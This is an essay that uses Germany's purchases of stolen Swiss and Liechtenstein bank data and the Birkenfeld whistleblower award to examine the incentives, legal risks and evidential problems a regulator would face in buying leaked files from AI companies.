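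Kieber could not enjoy his money openly. In March 2008 Liechtenstein's police announced a public search for him. *Wanted Person* (Liechtensteinische Landespolizei, 2008) mentions media reports that the BND had given him a new identity and travel documents.

### The purchases that followed

North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, was the most active buyer. Between 2010 and 2014 it bought ten sets of data on clients of Swiss banks and one from Luxembourg for a total of €19.4 million, an average of about €1.8 million each. *International tax evasion, state purchases of confidential bank data and voluntary disclosures* (Bethmann and Kvasnicka, 2026) lists these purchases, based on press reports. The press named Credit Suisse, Julius Bär, UBS and Coutts among the banks.

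The federal tax office made its own first purchase, of data from Dubai, in 2021. In December 2025 North Rhine-Westphalia announced that it had bought a terabyte of data on clients of firms in seven places, including Panama, Singapore and the Cayman Islands, according to PwC's *Purchase of additional data concerning investments in offshore tax havens*. In the Federal Ministry of Finance's *Improving deterrence and detection* (2026), the federal finance and justice ministers promised in July 2026 to acquire data more systematically and strengthen whistleblower protection.

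### Did the money encourage theft?

The lawyer Valentin Pfisterer warned in *Walking a Fine Line* (2013) that generous payments had created a "business model" that might lead more bank employees to steal data. Kieber's case is weak evidence for this. He took the records when no government was known to be buying such data, and approached the BND about four years later, so the payment led him to disclose material he already had. The greater worry is that other employees could read about the millions Kieber was paid and then decide to copy data themselves.

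In March 2010 the federal government told parliament that sellers had offered data to German tax authorities in "numerous" cases since October 2009, and that most of it was of no interest. The government kept no statistics, so nobody can compare the number of offers before and after the Kieber affair. Even a good count wouldn't separate people who stole data for the money from people who already had the files at home.

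Leaks without any known payment also became more common. Johannesen and Stolper searched the front pages of a Swiss newspaper from 2008 to 2016 and found 12 later occasions when a list of offshore clients leaked or spread significantly. One was the Panama Papers, whose anonymous source gave the files to journalists without asking for money. Some of the increase in paid leaks might therefore have happened anyway, because bank records became easier to copy and public anger at tax havens grew.

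A Swiss prosecution provides more direct evidence that payment can encourage theft. A computer specialist at Julius Bär admitted copying client records and selling them to North Rhine-Westphalia for €1.1 million, after Germany's earlier purchases had made headlines. The prospect of payment very likely played a part. Payment probably encouraged some thefts, but there is no sound estimate of how many.

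### Why thousands of taxpayers confessed

German law let tax evaders escape prosecution if they made a full confession and paid what they owed before investigators opened a case. News of a purchase therefore frightened many evaders whose names were not in the data, because they had no way to check. In the last week of February 2010, after the authorities said they would buy a disc of Swiss data, the number of confessions in Germany doubled to nearly 4,000, according to DW's *Tax cheats* (2010).

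Bethmann and Kvasnicka measured this effect in North Rhine-Westphalia from January 2010 to November 2015. They counted confessions involving Swiss banks each month and estimated how many people would have made without any purchases, allowing for differences between years and a longer-term trend. In each of the first two months after news of a purchase, confessions were more than three times the expected number. The effect had faded by the fifth month. Confessions did not clearly rise in the month before the news. People reacted sooner when the press named a bank.

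The purchases led to an estimated 11,298 of the 22,487 confessions. At an average of €51,000 in extra tax per confession, that comes to €576 million, about 30 times what the state had paid for the data. North Rhine-Westphalia's own figure of €1.2 billion counts all offshore confessions in the period, including those that would have happened without the purchases.

The study had no comparison group, because North Rhine-Westphalia shared the data with the other German states. Other news could therefore have caused some of the confessions. On 16 April 2013 the press revealed another data purchase, and within a week it reported that Uli Hoeneß, president of the football club Bayern Munich, was under investigation over a Swiss account. Bethmann and Kvasnicka's model has no separate term for celebrity cases, so its estimate of the purchase's effect may include confessions that the Hoeneß case prompted.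 But Garz's *Cautionary Tales* estimates that press coverage of an average celebrity's tax trial raised the number of confessions by about 22.5%, which is far too little to explain a tripling.

Taxpayers feared exposure, and an unpaid leak can create that risk too. Johannesen and Stolper found that foreigners' deposits in tax havens fell by more than 10%, relative to deposits in other financial centres, in the quarter when the LGT leak became public. Later leaks had smaller effects. The study measures the effect of the leak, not of the BND's payment. The payment contributed to this effect only if the data would otherwise have stayed hidden, which is likely because Kieber had kept his copies for years and wanted money.

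Tax evaders will confess out of fear of a data purchase only if they know about it. One German client sued LGT for failing to warn him of the theft, arguing that he would have confessed in time to avoid a larger penalty. DW reported that a court in Liechtenstein awarded him €7.3 million.

The German ministers now want to abolish immunity for confessions in its current form, because they think it encourages people to confess only when they fear detection. If they succeed, future purchases of bank data would probably prompt fewer confessions. An AI regulator should not expect as many confessions as Germany received, because there are only a few leading AI companies and California's AI law does not offer them immunity for confessing.

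### What German courts allowed

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, the BVerfG, considered Kieber's data in *2 BvR 2101/09* (2010). Investigators had used the data to justify searching a couple's home, where they found an envelope of LGT documents. The couple argued that officials had committed a crime by buying the data and so could not base a search on it.

The Court rejected their complaint without deciding whether the officials had broken the law. The lower courts had assumed so and allowed the search anyway. German law has no general rule excluding unlawfully obtained evidence, so judges weigh the seriousness of the violation against the public interest in prosecuting crime. The rules on gathering evidence bind the state, so a crime the informant committed alone does not normally make the evidence unusable. The Court added that the records concerned dealings with a bank and so fell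 outside the most intimate part of private life, which German law protects absolutely.

The Constitutional Court relied on the lower courts' finding that Kieber approached the BND himself and that no official had told him to obtain the data. It said judges must exclude evidence at least where officials commit serious, deliberate or arbitrary violations that systematically disregard people's basic rights. The ruling decided only whether the data could support the suspicion needed for a search. PwC's *Constitutional Court allows house search on basis of stolen bank data* points out that the court left open whether purchased data could support a conviction without other evidence.

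The more often a government buys stolen data, the harder it is to argue that it merely accepts what people bring. In 2014 the constitutional court of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate allowed investigators to use another purchased disc, but warned that if purchases kept increasing, courts might have to treat the seller's theft as the state's own act. An AI regulator that advertised a standing price for companies' internal files would, from its first purchase, face the argument that the seller's theft was its own act.

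In 2015 Germany made it a crime to deal in unlawfully obtained data for gain or to harm someone, but exempted officials who acquire it for tax or criminal cases. A private donor cannot rely on that exemption.

### How Switzerland responded

German authorities did not promise sellers immunity from prosecution, and a German promise would not have bound Switzerland. Swiss law punishes people who break bank secrecy or pass business secrets to a foreign government. In 2010 Swiss police arrested an Austrian go-between in the Credit Suisse sale, and he died in custody before trial. The Credit Suisse employee who had supplied the data received a two-year suspended sentence in 2011. The Julius Bär specialist received a three-year sentence in 2013, only part of which was suspended.

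Switzerland also pursued the buyers, issuing arrest warrants in 2012 for three tax officials from North Rhine-Westphalia. The Swiss attorney general suspected them of giving specific instructions to gather information inside Credit Suisse, which would have been much more serious than accepting a disc of data that had already been collected. The state's leaders said the officials had only done their duty. Germany does not extradite its citizens to Switzerland, so the three were safe at home but risked arrest if they travelled to Switzerland.

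A Swiss agent spied on North Rhine-Westphalia's tax investigators, and a German court gave him a suspended sentence in 2017. North Rhine-Westphalia continued to buy bank data.

The German treasury received most of the money, although the sellers bore more of the risk. An employee of an American AI company who sold its test records to a foreign regulator would be in a similar position and could face the harsher American penalties for trade secret theft that benefits a foreign government.

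### Bradley Birkenfeld's prison sentence and award

The United States paid far more to Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker who had helped commit the fraud he reported. While working for UBS in Switzerland, he helped rich Americans hide money from the tax authorities. In 2007 he began to tell the US government how the bank did it. UBS paid $780 million in 2009 to settle the criminal case and agreed to hand over details of more than 4,000 accounts.

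Birkenfeld pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2008 and served about two and a half years of a 40-month sentence. In September 2012, weeks after he left prison, the IRS awarded him $104 million.

Birkenfeld had asked the Justice Department for immunity before telling it everything, and the department refused. Prosecutors said he then concealed his own work for his biggest client, the property billionaire Igor Olenicoff. At the sentencing, the lead prosecutor said Birkenfeld would probably have avoided prosecution if he had been open about that work. His supporters reply that he had told Senate investigators about Olenicoff.

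The IRS decides tax awards and the Justice Department decides charges, so earning an award doesn't protect anyone from prison. The tax law denies an award to people convicted for planning and starting the scheme, but this didn't exclude Birkenfeld because he had joined one that already existed. The SEC's stricter rules would have excluded him because of his conviction.

Paying him was a good bargain for the government, which learned how the fraud worked from someone who had sold it to clients. It is less clear what other bankers would have concluded from his case. The award was enormous, but he couldn't have counted on it, and he went to prison before he received it.

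An AI tester who helped write a misleading safety report would face the same problem. Her lawyer should try to negotiate protection with prosecutors before she describes her part in it, and she should then leave nothing out. A donor can pay for the lawyer but can't promise immunity.

### How buying data can distort the evidence

US investigators could question Birkenfeld about what UBS's records meant, but people accused based on Kieber's disc had no such opportunity. The couple in the Constitutional Court case asked for the record of how investigators had obtained the disc and the transcript of any interview with the seller, but prosecutors replied that they had neither.

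Kieber would have been a poor witness in any case. *Kieber Sale of Liechtenstein Data Triggers Backlash* (Katz and Gallu, 2008) reports that he had bought a flat in Barcelona with a bogus cheque and tried to blackmail Liechtenstein's prince.

His data was also old and incomplete. Reuters described four disks covering about 1,400 client relationships from before 2002, according to ABA Journal's *Spy Saga Sparked Liechtenstein Tax Probe*. By the time of the Zumwinkel raid, a client might have closed the account or declared it. Any seller also chooses what to copy, so he could leave out a friend, or a client who had paid him to do so, and the records he sold could all still be accurate.

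Someone can alter a list after the government receives it, too. In 2010 France gave Greece the names of about 2,000 people with accounts at HSBC in Geneva, taken from files that a bank technician had copied. When Greek prosecutors compared the list with a second copy from France, they found that three relatives of a former finance minister, George Papaconstantinou, were missing from the first. In 2015 a Greek court convicted him of tampering with the document and gave him a suspended sentence. A buyer who gets the only copy from a seller in hiding could not make that comparison.

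German authorities had several ways to limit these risks. The state that received an offer checked the data's value before buying it, and consulted the federal finance ministry in important cases. Authorities turned down offers that were no use to them. After a purchase, investigators compared the names with tax returns and searched for the clients' own papers. A false entry could still lead to a search of an innocent person's home, but would be unlikely to lead to a conviction.

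### What a buyer of AI files would have to check

Much of this depends on the nature of bank records. If a disc shows that a client earned €50,000 in interest and her tax return shows none, investigators have a specific discrepancy to pursue without having to trust the person who sold them the disc.

Suppose a regulator buys a memo recording that an AI company cut a safety test from four weeks to four days. The regulator could compare the memo with the company's published promises, but that would not show what the company did afterwards. It may have repeated the test properly a month later, or the memo may describe a plan that managers rejected. A seller who is paid for alarming material has a reason to leave out an email that explains it. A single memo is also much easier to forge than thousands of account records that must match clients' own papers.

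A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show that nobody has changed the file since a certain date, but not that the file was genuine to begin with. To check that, the regulator would need the original test log, the messages before and after the memo, and an explanation from the people who ran the test. It should use its legal powers to get these from the company, because paying the seller to fetch them could mean paying for a second theft.

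A private buyer can ask the company for its account but usually can't make it answer. The German approach of buying a lead and then searching for proof therefore suits a government much better than a safety charity. If the model is publicly available, a charity could ask outside experts to repeat the test, though the company may have changed the model since the original test.

Bank data that leaks again after a purchase can expose clients' finances, while a second leak of an AI company's files could release model weights or weapons instructions. An insider in a hurry may copy a whole folder without knowing what is in it. A terabyte, the amount of data North Rhine-Westphalia bought in 2025, can hold 500 billion model weights at two bytes each.

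A regulator should therefore refuse to accept whole drives. The insider could describe the relevant records to a lawyer, and the regulator could then demand those records from the company. If someone has already sent a drive, a few cleared experts should examine it on a computer with no network connection and separate the safety evidence from the rest. Even then, the regulator would hold a second copy of files that the company may have been right to keep secret.
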